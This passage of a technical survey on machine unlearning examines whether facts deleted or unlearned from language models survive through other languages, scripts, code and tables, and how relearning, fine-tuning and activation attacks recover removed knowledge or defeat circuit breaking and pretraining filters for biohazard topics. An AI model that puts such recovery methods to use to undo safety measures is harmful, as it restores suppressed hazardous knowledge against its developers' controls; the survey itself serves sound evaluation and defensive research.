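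A removal test therefore has to estimate what a model could guess. For invented facts, researchers can ask a model that never trained on them, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did when they chose questions so specific that the unmodified model gave the right answers almost no probability. No such model exists for a real fact like Curie's birthplace. A rough substitute would be to ask about obscure Polish scientists of her generation and count how often the model says "Warsaw". If it says "Warsaw" for most of them, a correct answer about Curie is weak evidence that the model remembers her birthplace, and deleting more documents about her won't change that answer.

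### How the training text affects later unlearning

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that facts learned from varied wording were easier to unlearn, even though varied wording makes a fact harder to delete from the data. They fine-tuned three models on facts about fictitious people, with either one description per fact or several paraphrases. They then unlearned some of the facts, either with gradient ascent or by training a copy of the model intensively on the forget set and subtracting the resulting weight change (the task vector) from the original model. The forget set contained the training text itself, one new wording, or several new wordings.

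Their main score compares how fast the target facts and the retained facts fade as unlearning gets stronger. A score of 0.5 means both fade at the same rate, and higher scores mean the unlearning is more selective. By their count, the models trained on paraphrases did at least as well in 44 of 48 comparisons, but the advantage averaged only about 0.03. The score also measures each model against its own starting point, and the paraphrase-trained models started with more knowledge. Llama-2-7B gave the right words in unseen sentences an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 after training on single descriptions.

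Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about names might explain the advantage, since a fact the model can retrieve from the person's name may be easier to target than one spread over a whole text. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The way facts were combined in a passage had a larger effect. When the training text consisted of short biographies that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, scores fell to between 0.45 and 0.61, mostly close to 0.5. Scores improved in every setting when the request was to forget everything about twelve people instead of 100 facts scattered across many people. They also improved by 0.09 to 0.14 when each biography listed its facts in separate sentences instead of combining them.

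Real requests often resemble the hard case. Someone may want a model to forget their home address but not their published work, and a newspaper profile may give both in one paragraph. Wu and colleagues worked only with fine-tuned models and invented people, so the effect in pretraining is unknown. They suggest that developers rewrite training text in advance to separate the facts that people are likely to want removed. Separating these facts lets developers wait for removal requests, although deleting them before training would seem simpler. Wu and colleagues point out that some public figures will want their family details removed while others won't, and most will only say so after the model is in use.

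## How knowledge survives through other languages, code and structured data

A removal list built by searching for "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw" will not include a Persian biography of her, because Persian spells both names in a different script. If the biography stays in the training data, the model may still learn the fact from it and may then be able to state it in English. Unlearning updates have a similar weakness, because developers usually apply them with text in one language. Researchers have tested both problems, though mostly with small models or invented facts. There is much less evidence on code, tables and databases.

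### Deleting facts from Persian text

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* tests what happens when a fact is removed from the training text in one language but remains in another. The researchers started with a 572-million-weight model trained only on English text and code. They continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with some English and code so that it would retain what it had already learned. They trained five versions, each on a different edit of the Persian text.

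The edits targeted SIFT, a set of 500 facts covering 20 relations. The researchers tested each fact by having the model choose among the right answer and four plausible wrong ones. For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, the wrong answers were other major Iranian cities. Guessing would score 20%, but the English model scored 26.0% in Persian before it had seen any Persian text, so the researchers treat 26.0% as the floor.

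| Persian training text | Text removed | Accuracy in Persian | On facts it got right in English | On facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | n/a | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
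| Subject sentences replaced with neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
| Without random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The random control removed nearly as much text as the subject deletion but did not lower accuracy, so the drop to 32.4% must come from losing text about the subjects. Deleting only the sentences that name both subject and object cut accuracy above the floor by about a third, and deleting every mention of the subject cut it by about two-thirds.

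The researchers suggest that the narrower deletion fails because models connect names across sentences. It would remove nothing from "Marie Curie was a physicist. She was born in Warsaw," because neither sentence contains both names. The last column offers some support for this explanation. The model is unlikely to have carried over from English a fact it gets wrong in English, yet it got 71 such facts right after the narrower deletion and 59 after the broader one. The difference is only 12 facts, and each condition had one training run.

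Deleting every mention of Curie also deletes the Persian spelling of her name, so the model might still hold the fact from English but fail to recognise who the question is about. The researchers used the neutral sentences to test this, since they restore the name without any relevant facts. Adding them lowered accuracy on fill-in statements but raised it by 2.9 percentage points in a question-and-answer format, so the missing name remains a possible explanation.

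### How much crosses from English

The fourth column is the study's Transfer score, the accuracy in Persian on facts that the model gets right in English. After the subject deletion, the model got 258 facts right in English and 103 of those right in Persian, or 39.9%. Some facts are easier to guess in any language, so this score should be compared with the model's Persian accuracy on facts it got wrong in English, which was 15.5 points lower. For the original English model, which had no way to transfer knowledge into Persian, the gap was only 3.4 points. Some of the model's English knowledge evidently transferred to Persian, but most of it did not.

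Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in English. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions scored near the floor, while those with 100,000 to 10 million scored 46% to 51%. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 English mentions and a Transfer score of 25.0%, compared with 196,000 mentions and 41.5% for the others. Even for the best-known subjects, Transfer scores were much lower than those of the model trained on the complete Persian text, which scored 82% on subjects with 1 million to 10 million English mentions.

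Weak transfer helps deletion, because a document the developer missed in one language does little to preserve the fact in another. But Persian and English are close to the best case for deletion because they share no script. The model has to learn that two unrelated strings of characters name the same person, whereas "Marie Curie" looks the same in English, French and German. The model was also very small. The researchers cite earlier work in which larger models recalled more facts without transferring them much better, but that work compared finished models and did not involve deletion.

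The edits also hardly affected accuracy in English, which was 52.6% with the complete Persian text and 51.6% after the subject deletion. To remove the fact, a developer has to search every language in which the corpus states it, with a separate list of spellings for each.

### How far unlearning in one language spreads

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, ran the largest test of unlearning across languages, with 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned small versions of three model families on invented facts, mostly in one language at a time. They then made the models unlearn some of the facts in that language and asked about those facts in the others. They stopped each method once it had removed about 95% of the knowledge in the language used for unlearning, so that no method could look better by running longer.

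The measure uses a reference model that never trained on the target facts. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80, the reference gives it 0.10, and the unlearned model gives it 0.17. Unlearning has closed 0.63 of the 0.70 gap, which counts as 90% removal. The table averages over 81 fine-tuned models, each unlearned with three methods. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

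| Method | Question and answer in the unlearned language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% |

Skow and colleagues write that fewer than 20% of the alternative routes to a fact closed as fully as the original one, but in their table this is true only of RMU. GradDiff closed most of them, but its average of 110.5% means that it pushed answers below the level of a model that had never seen the facts, which suggests damage as well as removal. The percentages for other languages are also based on a small amount of knowledge. Fine-tuning had raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in the language used for fine-tuning, but by only 0.09 when both question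 and answer were in another language.

Two other studies taught a model the same facts in ten languages, unlearned them in one, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) found that forgetting in Aya-Expanse 8B stayed mostly within the language used for unlearning, with some spread between related or widely used pairs such as English and French. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that all six methods tested on Llama-3.1-8B also removed most of the facts in the other nine languages.

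The studies use different models and measures, but the difference in how much they unlearned may matter more. Farashah and colleagues removed facts about two of 200 invented authors, or 1% of what they had taught. Shao and colleagues removed one of every two facts, which takes far more updates and can cause more side effects. Farashah and colleagues also report that three methods gave similar results, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. This need not conflict with the table above, because the correlations only measure agreement on which pairs of languages affect each other most. Two methods can agree on that and still differ greatly in how much they remove.

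### Direction and script

Unlearning in English tends to carry over to other languages better than unlearning in other languages carries over to English. With GradDiff, Shao and colleagues found that unlearning in English left a ROUGE-L (word-overlap) score of 0.009 in Bengali, while unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English. Scores averaged 0.766 before unlearning. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) also found that English worked better as the source, and suggest that this is because the models trained on more English.

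Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, independently varied the language in which a model learns a fact and the language in which it unlearns it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on facts about invented authors in one of five languages, then had it unlearn a few of those authors by training it to answer "I don't know" to questions about them. A model taught in Turkish scored 99 out of 100 when asked in Turkish and only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning the English versions of the questions still lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. The same procedure lowered the score of a model taught in German by 41 points and one taught in Russian by 10, and had no effect on one taught in Chinese. German and Turkish share the Latin alphabet with English, so script probably matters, but five languages are too few to separate its effect from those of other differences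 between the languages.

Xiang and colleagues taught a model facts in English, then asked about them in German. It scored 11 when it answered in German and 72 when told to answer in English. The score of 11 is therefore misleading, because a model can understand a question in one language without being able to phrase the answer in it. Shao and colleagues found instead that forcing their model to answer in a different language lowered its scores. This is probably because their model was trained to answer in all ten languages, so switching made the task harder, whereas a model that learned a fact in one language does best when it can answer in that language.

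A fact unlearned in one script can survive in another script of the same language. In an example from Skow and colleagues, a model unlearned a fact through Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with the answers still in Hindi script. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the Latin version of the question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Hindi script. Lizzo and Heck report that Latin-script Hindi helps unlearning spread, because unlearning in it removed more from ordinary Hindi than unlearning in English did. The two findings are compatible, since unlearning in Latin-script Hindi can work better than unlearning in English and still leave most of the knowledge in place.

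The studies disagree about which other properties of a language matter. Farashah and colleagues found that similar grammar predicted the spread best. Skow and colleagues list Russian, Chinese and many less widely used languages among those where facts were hardest to remove.

Lizzo and Heck also conclude that most methods fail in languages other than the one used for unlearning. But their test was strict, and apart from NPO, which did substantial damage, the standard methods did not reliably pass it even when both unlearning and testing were in English. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of language. The only method that passed consistently was their own, which finds the directions in the weights that carry the target facts and removes them.

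### Telling removal from damage

A model that has become worse at Arabic will also fail questions about the target facts in Arabic. To detect this, Shao and colleagues paired each target fact with a similar one the model was supposed to keep. For example, they might remove a fact about Hurricane Helene and keep the matching fact about Hurricane Milton. They also measured reading comprehension in all ten languages. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for facts the model should forget in every language.

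| Model | Targets, unlearned language | Targets, other languages | Similar facts, unlearned language | Similar facts, other languages | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 80.9% |
| Retrained without targets | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 80.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 56.0% |
| GradDiff | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 | 71.9% |
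| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 | 56.7% |
| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 | 61.1% |

The retrained model still scores 0.208 on the targets because a wrong answer can share words with the right one. All four methods scored lower than that in the other languages, so they removed more than the influence of the target facts. NPO and SimNPO look selective in the language used for unlearning, where the retain set protected the similar facts, but scores on those facts fell by almost half in the other languages. With SimNPO, scores in the other languages fell by 0.60 on the targets and 0.33 on the similar facts, so more than half of the apparent forgetting could be general damage.

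A comprehension test alone can miss this. In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tried to remove facts from one language while keeping them in the others. After gradient ascent, reading comprehension was 78.7%, close to the original 80.9%, but the score for similar facts had fallen from above 0.8 to 0.078 in the unlearned language and 0.157 in the others. None of the six methods confined the forgetting to one language.

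Unlearning in one language can do the most damage to another. Farashah and colleagues found that unlearning in Korean raised perplexity most in Japanese, and unlearning in Hindi raised it most in Farsi. Unlearning in English raised perplexity least, by an average of 0.55 across the ten languages, compared with 1.44 for unlearning in Farsi.

### Unlearning in several languages at once

A developer can translate the forget set and unlearn in many languages at once. Lizzo and Heck did this with every language except one and found that, whichever language they left out, they removed more knowledge from it than by unlearning in a single language. But Skow and colleagues found that including all the languages did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in several languages.

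As a compromise, they unlearned in three of six languages and tested the other three. An average choice of three left 25% to 54% of the knowledge in the omitted languages, depending on the model and the set of languages. Their method, COVER, chooses the languages in which the model's representations of harmless sentences are most similar to those in the omitted languages. This reduced the remaining knowledge by 8% to 27% on invented facts, but by only 3% to 6% on human-translated news articles when the test prompts came from the start of an article. In a check of written answers across all six languages, models unlearned with COVER's choices still revealed the full answer about a quarter of the time.

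Facts can survive even when a developer unlearns them in every language used for training. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then unlearned some of those facts in the same eight. They measured how many of the facts that the model failed to give in one language it still gave in another. When they used NPO to unlearn 5% of the facts, the average was 31% for the other seven languages and 15% for Afrikaans and Spanish, which they had used in neither training nor unlearning. When they unlearned 1%, the figures fell to 15% and 10%, but these are based on only 38 questions. They also kept people's names in Latin letters in every language, which probably made it easier for facts to spread between languages.

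### Code, tables and databases

None of these studies deleted a fact from prose, left it in code or a table, and retrained the model, so there is only indirect evidence that a model can still learn the fact from structured records. The claim is plausible because such records often state facts in ways that the usual searches miss.

Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, lists Curie's birthplace as property P19 with the value Q270, and a separate entry identifies Q270 as Warsaw. A search for passages containing both "Curie" and "Warsaw" would find neither entry. Programmers often shorten names too, so a line of code might link "curie_m" to "WAW", Warsaw's airport abbreviation. Metadata can also split a fact, as when a page has the category "People from Warsaw" and Curie's name is only in the title.

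BM25's length penalty causes a further problem with long files. Suppose a table is 200 times as long as the average document and mentions Curie once. With common settings (k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75), that mention adds about one-eightieth as much to the table's score as it would to the score of a document of average length. Splitting the table into short passages removes the penalty, but it can separate Curie's row from the heading that labels the third column as birthplace. Gradient methods don't need matching words, but the signal from one relevant row among thousands would be diluted, as Yu and colleagues found with ordinary documents.

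A classifier trained on prose can miss tables and code for a different reason. It learns which words and phrases tend to occur in text about a subject, and a table row or a list of identifiers contains few of them. If all its positive examples were articles and forum posts, it wasn't trained to recognise the same information in a column of numbers. Testing it on more articles won't reveal the problem, so the developer has to test it on labelled tables and code.

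It is less clear whether a model learns usable facts from structured records. The SIFT results suggest that it can connect a subject and an object in separate sentences, which is similar to connecting a table row with its heading. CleanSlate found song lyrics in a Python file, but that doesn't show that a model learned them from it. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with single biographies suggest that a model may not learn usable facts from a database, which usually states each fact in one fixed form, although varied text about other people might make up for that.

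Researchers could test whether knowledge survives through other formats by planting invented facts in both prose and one other format, such as a table, a database dump or a code file. They would then delete the prose, retrain, and compare the model with one that had never seen the facts. Each fact should appear equally often in every format. Otherwise, a weak result for tables might only mean that the model saw the tables less often.

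A developer can at least search for more than English names. A text search can miss facts in Wikidata because it stores them using identifiers, but Wikidata also lists the names of people and places in many languages alongside those identifiers. The developer can search for these spellings and codes to find the same facts elsewhere.

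## Testing whether an unlearned model still holds the knowledge

An unlearned model that no longer outputs Marie Curie's birthplace may have lost the fact or only become worse at producing it. Ordinary questions can't distinguish these cases. The right result is also unclear, because a model retrained without the forget set might still hold the fact.

### Two standards that can disagree

A developer can hold the model to a retraining standard, under which it must match a model retrained without the forget set, or to a knowledge standard, under which it must lack the fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the knowledge standard a precise form. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other year, the unlearned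 weights should not be predictably different. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure, this means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Exact unlearning satisfies this condition only if the retain set contains no information about Y. If thirty-nine other documents in that set say Curie was born in Warsaw, a model retrained on it would still learn the fact, and an unlearned model that perfectly matches the retrained one would contain it too.

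Suppose the original model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 and the retrained model gives it 0.93. An unlearned model at 0.93 meets the retraining standard but fails the knowledge standard, while one at 0.01 does the reverse. By the retraining standard, leaving the original model unchanged would be better than lowering the probability to 0.01.

Unlearning sometimes moves a model further from one retrained without the data. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had the unlearned model and this reference model each generate outputs, then compared the probabilities the two models assigned to them. On TOFU and an image-generation benchmark, methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual measures failed to match the reference model, and many left the unlearned model further from it than the original had been.

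*DUSK* (2025) is a benchmark based on the retraining standard. Each document contains some facts it shares with other documents and some unique to it, and after a deletion the model should lose only the unique ones. A method that removed Curie's birthplace completely would lose marks if the remaining documents also stated it. Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model without the evidence may confidently name the wrong city, and that under the retraining standard a correctly unlearned model should then do the same.

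Many unlearning algorithms may also be unable to meet the retraining standard. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers models trained in several stages, as language models are. It concludes that an algorithm can't match retraining if it uses only gradients from the forget set and has no information about the order in which the model learned its data. This limit applies to a developer who runs gradient ascent on a removal list.

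### Relearning some facts and testing others

Many relearning tests fine-tune the model on the removed facts and measure how quickly it can answer questions about them again. Without a baseline, a quick return could mean that the model still held the facts or that it learned them afresh. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the removed facts into two groups, T and V, chosen so that knowing T doesn't help in guessing V. They unlearn both groups, fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. If accuracy on V recovers, the information must have still been in the weights, because T didn't contain it.

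The test mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Three datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. A fourth covered the birth years of invented people, which the model learned through fine-tuning. The unlearning methods were GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on the facts to be kept fell by at most 5%. Unlearning used plain sentences, while relearning and testing used multiple-choice questions.

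The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy to 25% on questions the model was meant to keep answering, fine-tuning restored high accuracy on the event dates.

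The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 57%, which still recovers about 80% of the original model's lead over guessing.

For the invented birth years, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. That is close to the lowest possible result, because a model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% after fine-tuning on T, and the original model presumably scored near 100%. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. Their warning applies to TOFU and most of the other benchmarks with invented people.

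*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) finds a similar difference in models that handle both images and text, which forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. It suggests that this may be because the weights from before fine-tuning lack the fine-tuned fact but keep everything else, whereas there is no such earlier model for a pretrained fact. Under the paper's assumptions, any nearby set of weights that lacks a pretrained fact must also lose some other knowledge.

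### What recovery proves

Recovery on V is strong evidence that the model fails the knowledge standard, provided T and V are independent. It is not evidence that the model fails the retraining standard, because the model may have learned the recovered facts from documents outside the forget set. To test for leftover influence, the developer has to fine-tune a retrained model in the same way and compare the two. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses this comparison to judge measures of forgetting, and requires that a measure not improve faster when the unlearned model is fine-tuned than when a model trained only on the retain set is.

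A failure to recover the facts in V is weaker evidence than a success. Deeb and Roger point out that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on T might undo the hiding for T and leave V hidden. They did check that the test can find facts known to be present. They taught a model invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the hidden facts rose from 35% after unlearning to 83% after relearning.

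Target-knowledge scores can also recover because fine-tuning repairs general damage from unlearning, in which case scores rise on everything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore also measures retained and general knowledge before and after relearning. Those scores should stay roughly flat if the attack has recovered the target knowledge in particular.

The choice of fine-tuning text also affects whether forgotten knowledge returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared fine-tuning on harmless text about the same topic as the removed content with fine-tuning on text that had a similar sentence structure. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the text on the same topic recovered nothing, even with many fine-tuning steps, while the structurally similar text restored the forgotten keywords after a few. For Curie, a list of other scientists' birthplaces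 might be a stricter test than an essay about radium.

### Imitating a model that never saw the data

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when an unlearned model matches its target almost perfectly. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the oracle almost exactly.

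The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The student that started from the bilingual weights learned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A language can't be split into independent halves the way Deeb and Roger split their facts, so the evidence here is the difference in learning speed. The oracle provides a baseline, which such comparisons often lack.

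This is a problem for any method that only tries to match outputs. Even at its best, datamodel matching reproduces the student that started from the bilingual weights, and KLoM would give that student a good score because it compares only outputs. DareU has the same weakness. The experiment removed half of a small model's training data, and the results might differ for a single fact, but there's no obvious reason to expect a closer match in the weights when the target is smaller.

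Matching outputs may be enough if users can only send prompts to a hosted model, but not if the developer releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model.

The student with random starting weights also points to a remedy. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then trained a fresh one on its outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model relearned much more slowly than the unlearned one, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Their cheaper variant, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

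θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old weights to give up. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α gives more resistance to relearning but requires more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute.

That is a small saving, though a developer who already plans to distill a model for other reasons would need little extra work. The results were also weaker on WMDP. Gemma-2-2B lost 4.88 points on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. They also did not test whether distillation passes on facts that the unlearned model still outputs. If a rephrased question gets "Warsaw" out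 of the unlearned model, the fresh model could learn it too.

Few 2026 tests of language models compare an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch, and the clearest example concerns a whole topic. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion weights on filtered text. At the largest size, a model unlearned with RMU needed between 1.5 and 13 times fewer tokens than the filtered models to regain the lost ability, depending on the filter. No published test appears to make this comparison for facts removed using a traced list of documents.

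### Passing in one language and failing in another

TOFU uses a version of the retraining standard. For each question, it computes a truth ratio, which compares the probability of the right answer with that of wrong ones. It then tests statistically whether the unlearned model's ratios differ from those of a reference model trained only on the retain set. The unlearned model passes if the p-value is above 0.1.

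Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, argue that passing one such test can't support a privacy claim. They draw on their earlier multilingual experiments, in which they used their own method to make Llama 3 unlearn facts in English. The model passed in English, with a p-value of 0.257, and also in Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi script, with a p-value of 0.0396. They recommend testing at three levels: the original questions, then the same facts through paraphrases, translations and other scripts, then deliberate attacks such as relearning. They don't claim that passing all three would certify deletion.

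The recommendation is sound, but the Hindi failure is weaker evidence that the facts survived than it appears, because the statistical test detects any difference from the reference model, including damage. In the same experiments, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's general usefulness score to zero, and the resulting model failed the criterion by a wider margin than the model before unlearning, even though a model so badly damaged is very unlikely to reveal facts. Unlearning in English also lowered the usefulness score in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, so the facts may have survived in Hindi, or the model may have become worse at Hindi than the reference. A relearning test with held-out facts could help distinguish between these explanations.

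### A protocol for checking a traced removal

After a developer has traced a set of facts and either retrained the model without the listed documents or unlearned them, the following checks would catch most of the errors described so far.

1. State which standard applies. For the retraining standard, train a reference model without the removal list, or the closest affordable substitute.
2. Work with a batch of facts that don't help to predict one another, and divide it into five parts. Each part serves once as V while the other four serve as T. With 100 facts the margin of error can reach 10 percentage points, and about 400 are needed to bring it down to 5.
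3. Ask for each fact in wordings that neither the tracing nor the unlearning used, including free completion, multiple choice and at least one other language. Report the wording that recovers the most facts as well as the average.
4. Test control facts, both related and unrelated to the targets.
5. Repeat the removal and the reference training with at least five seeds, and compare the difference between the two groups with the spread within each.
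6. Fine-tune every model on T with the same range of learning rates, then test V and the control facts again.

The comparison after relearning is the most informative part.

| Accuracy on V after relearning | Retrained reference low | Retrained reference high |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model low | No sign of hidden knowledge | Unlearning removed more than retraining would, or damaged the model |
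| Unlearned model high | The weights still hold knowledge from the forget set | The remaining documents teach the facts, so the list is too short for the knowledge standard |

A developer who retrained instead of unlearning has only the reference model, and a high score then means that the list missed too much.

Researchers could calibrate these checks without pretraining their own models. *Hubble* (2025) provides models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose pretraining data included inserted biographies and book passages. It also provides standard models trained without those insertions, which can serve as the reference.

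## Filtering hazardous topics out of pretraining data

A developer who wants a model to know nothing about making biological weapons has no list of facts to trace, and writing a complete one would be dangerous. The usual alternative is to filter by topic, removing every document on the subject before training. A topic filter doesn't need a trained model or queries about particular facts. It can remove paraphrases, commentary and supporting evidence as well as direct statements, as long as they look like text about the subject.

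### Keywords, classifiers and thresholds

The simplest topic filter deletes any document that contains enough terms from a list of keywords. This takes very little computation, but many harmless documents mention a listed term in passing. A classifier instead scores each document by how likely its text is to be on the topic, and the developer deletes everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold increases recall, the share of the hazardous documents that the filter catches, but usually reduces precision, the share of the deleted documents that are hazardous.

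High precision is hard to achieve because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of one million are hazardous, and a classifier catches 98% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Filtering then deletes 980 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 9% of the deleted documents are hazardous.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, combined both methods. They started with 24,453 biology papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, and the researchers discarded terms that were too common in other biology papers, which left 6,178. About 92% of the 410 million pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus without further checks. A classifier reviewed the rest. Nearly all the expert-labelled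 examples were scientific papers, so the researchers also trained the classifier on versions that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. The classifier rejected a document if any part of it scored at least about 0.01 (1%) for being on the topic. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

On a set of test documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on the training corpus is unknown, because the test set consisted largely of biology papers and of web pages that the list had already flagged, but it was probably much lower. The list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, while the list followed by the classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, removed 0.94%. The classifier therefore gave only about one in nine flagged documents a better than even chance of being on the topic. The two stages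 together still deleted a news report on oil prices and a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament, presumably because both discussed the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What WMDP measures

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 expert-written multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the history of bioterrorism. The questions ask for facts that are close to hazardous knowledge but harmless in themselves. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that WMDP's creators removed operationally sensitive information before releasing the benchmark.

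The benchmark is therefore only a proxy. A model could score well and still be unable to help anyone make a weapon, which also takes planning, practical laboratory skill and the ability to work with tools and images. A low score is more informative, because a model that lacks the background facts probably lacks the dangerous details too, but the benchmark doesn't test those details directly.

A model can also answer many of the questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three got right, which left 868 "robust" ones. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model sees one answer at a time, and the answer it gives the highest probability counts as its choice.

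### Training without the filtered documents

*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of English web text. A second stage, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The "strong" filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter was identical in the first stage, but in the second it kept some flagged documents that the classifier cleared, so it removed 4.96%. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the models trained on filtered data saw a little of the remaining text more than once.

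The general average in the table covers MMLU and three tests of reading and common sense.

| Filter | Robust multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier review in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the researchers scored the answers separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that remaining lead may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology, since removing the 405 questions that were easiest to guess wouldn't remove every clue.

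The table gives no good reason to prefer one filter over another, because the differences between them are small and each row is a single model. The weak filter's higher general average comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The experiment also had no control run with randomly chosen documents removed. But if losing 8% of the text had harmed the models in general, their other scores should have fallen too, and those scores hardly changed.

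### Resistance to fine-tuning

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and fine-tune them. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the 24,453 expert-selected papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The test was demanding because the papers included those that WMDP's creators had used to write its questions. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that trains the model to scramble its internal activations when it processes hazardous text.

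The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as models with these later safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Filtering did worse against one attack, which altered the model's activations directly and raised its multiple-choice scores. The attack failed when the researchers scored each answer separately, so it may have improved the model's guessing more than its knowledge.

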